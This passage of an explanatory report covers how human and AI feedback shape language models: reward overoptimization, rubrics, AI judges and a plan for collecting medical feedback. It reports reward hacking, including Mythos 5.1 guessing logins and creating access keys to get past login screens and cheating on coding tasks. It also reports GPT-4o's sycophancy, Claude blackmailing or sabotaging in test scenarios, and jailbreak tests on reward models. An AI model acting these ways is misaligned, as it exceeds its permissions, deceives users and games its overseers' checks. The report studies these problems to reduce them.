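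*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* measured how strongly people preferred one answer to another by asking labelers how much they would pay to replace one with the other. In one experiment, two "models" differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also say which they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favored the labelers' preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons. The whole difference comes from only 48 cases in which the two methods disagreed.

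The evidence from training a full language model is more mixed. The version trained on amounts did slightly better on differences that another AI model classed as substantive (47% against 45%) and worse on differences of style (56% against 67%). That trade-off is desirable if substance matters more, but the labelers never actually paid, and people may be careless with imaginary amounts.

### When people disagree

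The three questions in the table could also represent three people, for whom a developer has to choose a single answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on the users' comparisons would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users would have a little less to read, but a few could lose their chance of affording college.

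Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how bad this can get when each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1, and β again measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more.

Suppose a fifth of users value one answer, X, at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β = 5, the first group nearly always picks X over another answer, and the second group picks X 38% of the time. Overall, X wins 50% of its comparisons with any other answer, and the other answers also win half of their comparisons with one another. All the answers therefore look equally good, although X is worth 0.20 to the average user and each of the others only 0.08.

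If each person supplies one comparison, no method can avoid this kind of mistake in every case. Even with unlimited people, the worst-case ratio between the best average value and the value achieved is at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

as the number of possible answers grows. This is 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10, so the problem again gets worse as individual choices become more reliable. With several comparisons from each person, a method could in principle notice that the same people keep choosing X, but standard methods don't use that information.

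RLHF has a worse guarantee than this minimum. Its worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with β when training also has to keep the model close to its starting point. A method called Nash learning from human feedback does achieve the minimum. It looks for a model that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other model equally close to the starting point, rather than giving each answer a single score.

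The exponential result depends on labelers comparing a very different mix of answers from the one the model normally writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two mixes match. The result's practical importance is also disputed, and a later paper listed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its title. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary training does rank answers by their average value if, roughly, people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. The Pell Grant answer violates this condition because a few people value it far more than everyone else does.

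Labelers can also disagree because they had different instructions. Half of the HH-RLHF comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues used reward helpfulness, and the other half harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both.

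They then trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, and judged answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A wide range is a sign that the labels conflict, so this method can detect disagreement even when nobody has recorded who gave each label or why.

### How optimization magnifies small errors

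Reward models also make mistakes, and optimization leads to the answers they overrate, as Wentworth argued. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives one of three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model correctly ranks the first answer above the second, but it scores the rare third answer highest because of a superficial feature.

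If you drew random pairs of different answers, this reward model would be right about 92% of them. Now suppose it picks the best of n answers:

| Answers to choose from | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.47 |

The reward model's score keeps rising throughout, because a larger set is more likely to include the third answer.

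Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern at OpenAI. This would have required a huge number of human judgments, so they replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. This model labeled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized language models against the smaller reward models.

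True quality first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. When the smaller model simply picked the best of n answers, the gain in true quality closely followed

gain = d(a − bd)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's original output. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

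Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the quality the model reached at any given distance from that point, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

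For quality to fall, the errors have to favor particular kinds of answer that optimization can find, as a shared preference for length or agreement does. Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the improvement.

The decline isn't inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. Which answers the reward model misranks also matters. In simulations for *Chasing the Tail* (2025), reversing the order of the best answers made performance collapse under strong optimization, while a reward model that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly soon did almost as well as a perfect one. Overall accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model is safe to optimize.

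### What later work adds

Skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that with DPO and related methods, quality as judged by GPT-4 similarly rises and then falls. Correcting for length didn't prevent this. Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model helps, but each round brings a smaller improvement, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

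Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits the gain. With M comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%, and only if K is large enough. Raising K well above log M risks overoptimization for no benefit. The formula closely fit the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, including when the researchers added noise to the labels.

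This slow growth would also occur with ratings. The proof is based on how many different answers the labelers have judged, since a model can't reliably pick out a good answer that nobody has evaluated.

Quality can fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% at training step 15 to 33% at step 45. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

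In all these experiments, the researchers had some measure of quality to check against. Developers who rely on human approval often have none, so a bias that labelers share can hide a decline in quality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a version of this problem with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

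The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse.

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the case doesn't show that comparisons in particular are unsafe. But like a ranking, a thumbs-up doesn't record how much an answer helped. A user can give the same thumbs-up to a pleasant compliment and to advice that prevents a serious mistake. The user also gives it right away, before finding out whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

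Comparisons didn't reveal the problem before release, either. OpenAI tests new versions on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how much they use the model. In these tests, users seemed to like the update. The company's other evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used for release decisions measured sycophancy.

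Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking a release over concerns like these, even when the user tests look good.

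## Choosing and combining kinds of human feedback for frontier models

A comparison alone can't show a developer how much better the preferred answer is, or whether it is safe. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) therefore combine comparisons with other kinds of feedback, though they publish little about how they combine them.

### What laboratories disclose

Anthropic still pays people to choose between answers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the jobs of the company's crowd workers as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, but does not specify how much was used or whether people or models supplied the preferences.

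OpenAI is even less specific. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), "experienced professionals" helped create data that represents real knowledge work. The company doesn't say whether these professionals wrote, compared or scored answers, or wrote rubrics. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions only information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

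Models now do some of the work of writing training examples and grading answers. OpenAI says that its models may write examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, which contractors wrote by hand for InstructGPT in 2022. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the grader can be a language model or a fixed program. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes in how it grades answers during reinforcement learning. Neither company's training summary includes figures for how much of the grading people still do.

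### Writing the criteria down first

A pairwise comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why. With a rubric, an expert decides what a good answer must contain before anyone sees the answers. A doctor who has to check whether an answer gives the maximum daily dose is less likely to miss a wrong dose than one who reads for a general impression.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, turned rubrics into a reward for training:

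1. A language model reads the prompt and writes a list of weighted criteria for it. Another writes small programs to check exact requirements, such as a word limit.
2. The model in training writes its answers. A judge model marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the weighted average is the rubric score.
3. The judge model also gives each answer an overall score, because separate criteria can miss how an answer's strengths and weaknesses interact.
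4. The reward is the average of the rubric score, the share of programs the answer passes, and the overall score, all on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the overall score gradually counts for less.

On RewardBench 2, a test of how well judges pick the better answer, this method raised one open model's score from 66.3 to 78.1 and a newer one's from 80.0 to 85.1. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, so its knowledge may account for some of the improvement. A conventional reward model with only 8 billion parameters scored 84.1, so the rubrics did about as well as a good reward model without any human comparisons.

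Averaging scores is risky when one error matters more than everything else. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 5 points for a safe dose, 3 for a warning about other medicines and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. Answer A gives a safe dose, omits the warning and partly explains when to see a doctor, so it scores 0.6. Answer B recommends a dangerous dose but fully meets the other two criteria, so it scores 0.5. The reward is the average of this rubric score, a score of 1 or 0 for keeping to the word limit, and an overall rating. If both answers are rated 0.7 overall and only B keeps to the word limit, A's reward is (0.6 + 0 + 0.7)/3 = 0.43 and B's is (0.5 + 1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.73. Training would then favor the dangerous answer, so a dangerous dose should disqualify an answer regardless of its other scores.

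There is less evidence for rubrics written by people. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had AI judges grade how native-like answers were in 47 language varieties. When the judges saw one answer at a time, human-written rubrics made them 2.5 percentage points better, on average, at predicting which of two answers people had scored higher. When they saw both, the gain was about one point. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* showed that written criteria don't guarantee accurate judgments.

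### Letting a program check the result

For some tasks, developers can do without human judges. The model attempts the task, a program checks the result (for example, whether code passes its tests), and training makes successful attempts more likely. A confident tone doesn't affect the result, and the program can check far more attempts than people could, but it checks only what its author thought to include.

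Anthropic ran into this problem while training Mythos 5.1 to use computers through graphical interfaces. Some tasks started at a login screen but gave the model no password. The training rewarded models for guessing common logins such as "admin" and "admin123", or for creating new access keys to get past the screen.

Anthropic then built a separate test of this behavior. Every production Claude model in the test, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess a login in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20% of attempts. The company audited its computer-use tasks and found that about half either rewarded such tricks or made them possible. It removed those tasks from future training until it could improve them. Its earlier checks had missed many of the loopholes partly because it had tested the tasks on weaker models, which couldn't find them.

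An AI reviewer found that Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes on coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were much more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes across the models Anthropic compared. These figures include only the cheating that the reviewer recognized.

A program could check the dose in medical advice against a table, but it couldn't check whether the advice suits a frightened patient who has left out half their symptoms.

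### Editing an answer or using it as a guide

An edit is partly a demonstration and partly a comparison. A labeler reads the model's answer and changes only what is wrong. Developers can train the model to imitate the corrected version and record that the corrected version is better than the original.

Having a labeler correct a model's answer helps when both answers in a comparison would be wrong, because the labeler supplies a right one. It also isolates the error. Two answers that a model writes separately may differ in dose, length and tone, so a reward model may learn to favor the preferred answer's length or tone instead of its correct dose. If a doctor changes only the dose, the dose is the only possible reason for preferring the corrected answer.

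Editors may still overlook what a draft leaves out, as the programmers who edited AI-written code reviews probably did.

A model can also learn from a person's answer without copying its wording. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) first trained a small open model to imitate Reddit users' replies to people with personal problems. Raters with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation model above the original in only 23% to 26% of cases. The imitation models challenged people more, but often cynically.

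The researchers then had the original model write new replies, guided by a reconstruction of the reasoning behind each human reply. They trained it on the replies closest in approach to the human reply, and finished with reinforcement learning on quality scores from an AI judge. Raters expected this model to help people more in the long term than the original and liked the two about equally as immediate advice, but thought the new model's replies could do more harm. Plain imitation of Reddit users failed, but they aren't professional advisers, so training on doctors' demonstrations might still work.

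### Training on principles

Comparisons teach a model which answer people prefer, but the model may not learn a rule that applies in unfamiliar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining good conduct would work better. They used fictional scenarios in which Claude could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

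| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Took the harmful action |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

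To write each advice example, Claude drafted a user's dilemma from a section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and improved the draft. It then answered the user, reread the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. The examples barely helped without that last rewrite.

This is strong evidence that editing is valuable, although a model did the editing and people contributed the principles. It is less clear that the explanations themselves caused the improvement, because the rewrites may have improved the answers in other ways.

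The researchers also chose examples using scores from the preference model they used for RLHF. These examples worked even less well than the ones that reduced harmful actions to 15%. The researchers think the preference model's scores were a poor measure of good behavior in these scenarios, which were unlike most of the chats in Claude's safety training at the time.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that these methods don't replace good reinforcement learning. They don't expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating, as some of the computer-use tasks did.

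Anthropic has since tested AI agents that design this kind of alignment training. It calls the results early positive signals, but it hasn't tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Do AI judges also do better with pairs?

When AI judges see two answers together, they agree with people more often. In Whitehouse and colleagues' experiment, eight models graded answers from 1 to 5, either one at a time or two at once. Their grades matched people's scores on which answer was better, or whether the two tied, in 37% to 45% of cases when the models saw one answer at a time and 50% to 59% when they saw both.

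The people in that study had also seen both answers together, which may have favored the AI judges that did the same. Those judges scored both answers rather than picking a winner, so the experiment supports showing a judge two answers together but doesn't test asking it to choose between them.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that AI judges are easier to mislead when they choose between two answers than when they score each one alone. They recorded which of two answers each of four open models preferred, then had another model make the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairs when choosing and about 9% when scoring.

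A judge that gave every answer the same score would never switch, so the 9% doesn't by itself show that scoring is more accurate. But the researchers tested two of the judges on answers that had to follow three formatting instructions, so a program could check which answer was better. When the worse answer sounded assertive, the judges' accuracy fell sharply if they chose between the answers but stayed about the same if they scored them. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% when choosing.

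Smaller or older open models may be easier to mislead than the AI judges that laboratories use now. The result may not apply to people either, since examiners who compared essays showed no more bias toward length than examiners who marked them. For AI judges, a reasonable compromise is to show the judge both answers, ask it to score each, and test it on pairs where the worse answer sounds better.

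AI judges can also agree with one another without being right. In Kumar and colleagues' study, two AI judges agreed on which of two replies was closer in approach to a human reply 88% of the time when comparing each reply directly with the human one, and 75% of the time when scoring the texts separately. Yet when one judge picked the best of 64 replies, the improvement in quality was only 56% as large by the other judge's scores as by its own. Whitehouse and colleagues similarly found that AI judges overestimated how much a model had improved after training with an AI judge as its reward model. Developers therefore need people to check the final result, even if AI judges do most of the grading.

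### A collection plan for medical advice

Suppose a team has about 1,000 hours of doctors' time to improve a model's medical advice. Judging one answer takes 4 minutes, comparing two takes 6, and writing a good one takes 30. These times are invented, so a real team should measure its own.

| Step | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot of both formats | 200 comparisons, 400 ratings | 47 |
| Finding weak topics | 1,000 answers checked | 67 |
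| Demonstrations in weak topics | 600 answers written | 300 |
| Safety ratings in other topics | 3,000 answers rated | 200 |
| Comparisons of safe answers | 1,500 pairs | 150 |
| Slow checks by specialists | 240 items, one hour each | 240 |

For the pilot, specialists prepare 200 pairs of answers by adding a known error to one answer in each pair. In half of the pairs, they also make the worse answer longer and more confident. Some doctors then compare the pairs, while others rate the same answers one at a time. The team can choose between the two formats based on how noisy the judgments are and how long they take.

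It should also measure accuracy separately for the ordinary and reversed halves of the pairs. If doctors are right on 90% of the ordinary pairs but only 45% of the reversed ones, their overall accuracy of 67.5% hides a serious bias. Giving them reference material or asking them specifically about the dose might reduce that bias.

The team checks 50 of the model's answers in each of 20 topics to see how often they are good. If only 5% are good, more than 90% of pairs contain two bad answers. A doctor would have to read 20 answers on average to find a good one, which takes 80 minutes, while writing a demonstration takes 30 minutes.

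With these times, writing is faster whenever the model succeeds less than 4/30, or about 13%, of the time. Suppose four topics fall below that rate, so doctors write 150 answers for each. Editing the model's answers could be even faster if they usually contain only one mistake.

**Safety ratings.** For the other 16 topics, the model writes four answers to each of 750 questions. Doctors use agreed examples of safe and unsafe advice to decide whether following each answer could cause serious harm. Comparisons can't replace these ratings, because both answers in a pair may be dangerous.

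**Comparisons.** Doctors compare only answers that passed the safety check, about two pairs per question, and choose the answer in each pair that would help the patient more. The team also needs training pairs in which a safe answer beats an unsafe one, or the reward model may never learn to recognize unsafe answers. The team can create these pairs from the safety ratings, without more comparisons from doctors.

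Brown and colleagues' method normally ranks examples of bad behavior below everything the program itself does. In a task where the program could easily behave just as badly, they ranked the bad examples only below good ones. The team should do the same with its unsafe answers, because they came from the model it is training.

**Specialist checks.** Specialists review 150 randomly chosen answers that passed the safety rating, 60 comparisons and 30 demonstrations, spending an hour on each with reference material. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 answers are unsafe and doctors miss 10% of them. About 2.4% of the answers that passed would be unsafe, and the specialists would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If they find none, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. If most of the comparisons they overturn had been won by the longer answer, the doctors were probably rewarding length.

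After training, the team should measure the model's success rate on each topic again. On topics where the rate has risen from 5% to 40%, a doctor can find a good answer in about 10 minutes, so the next round should use comparisons instead of demonstrations.
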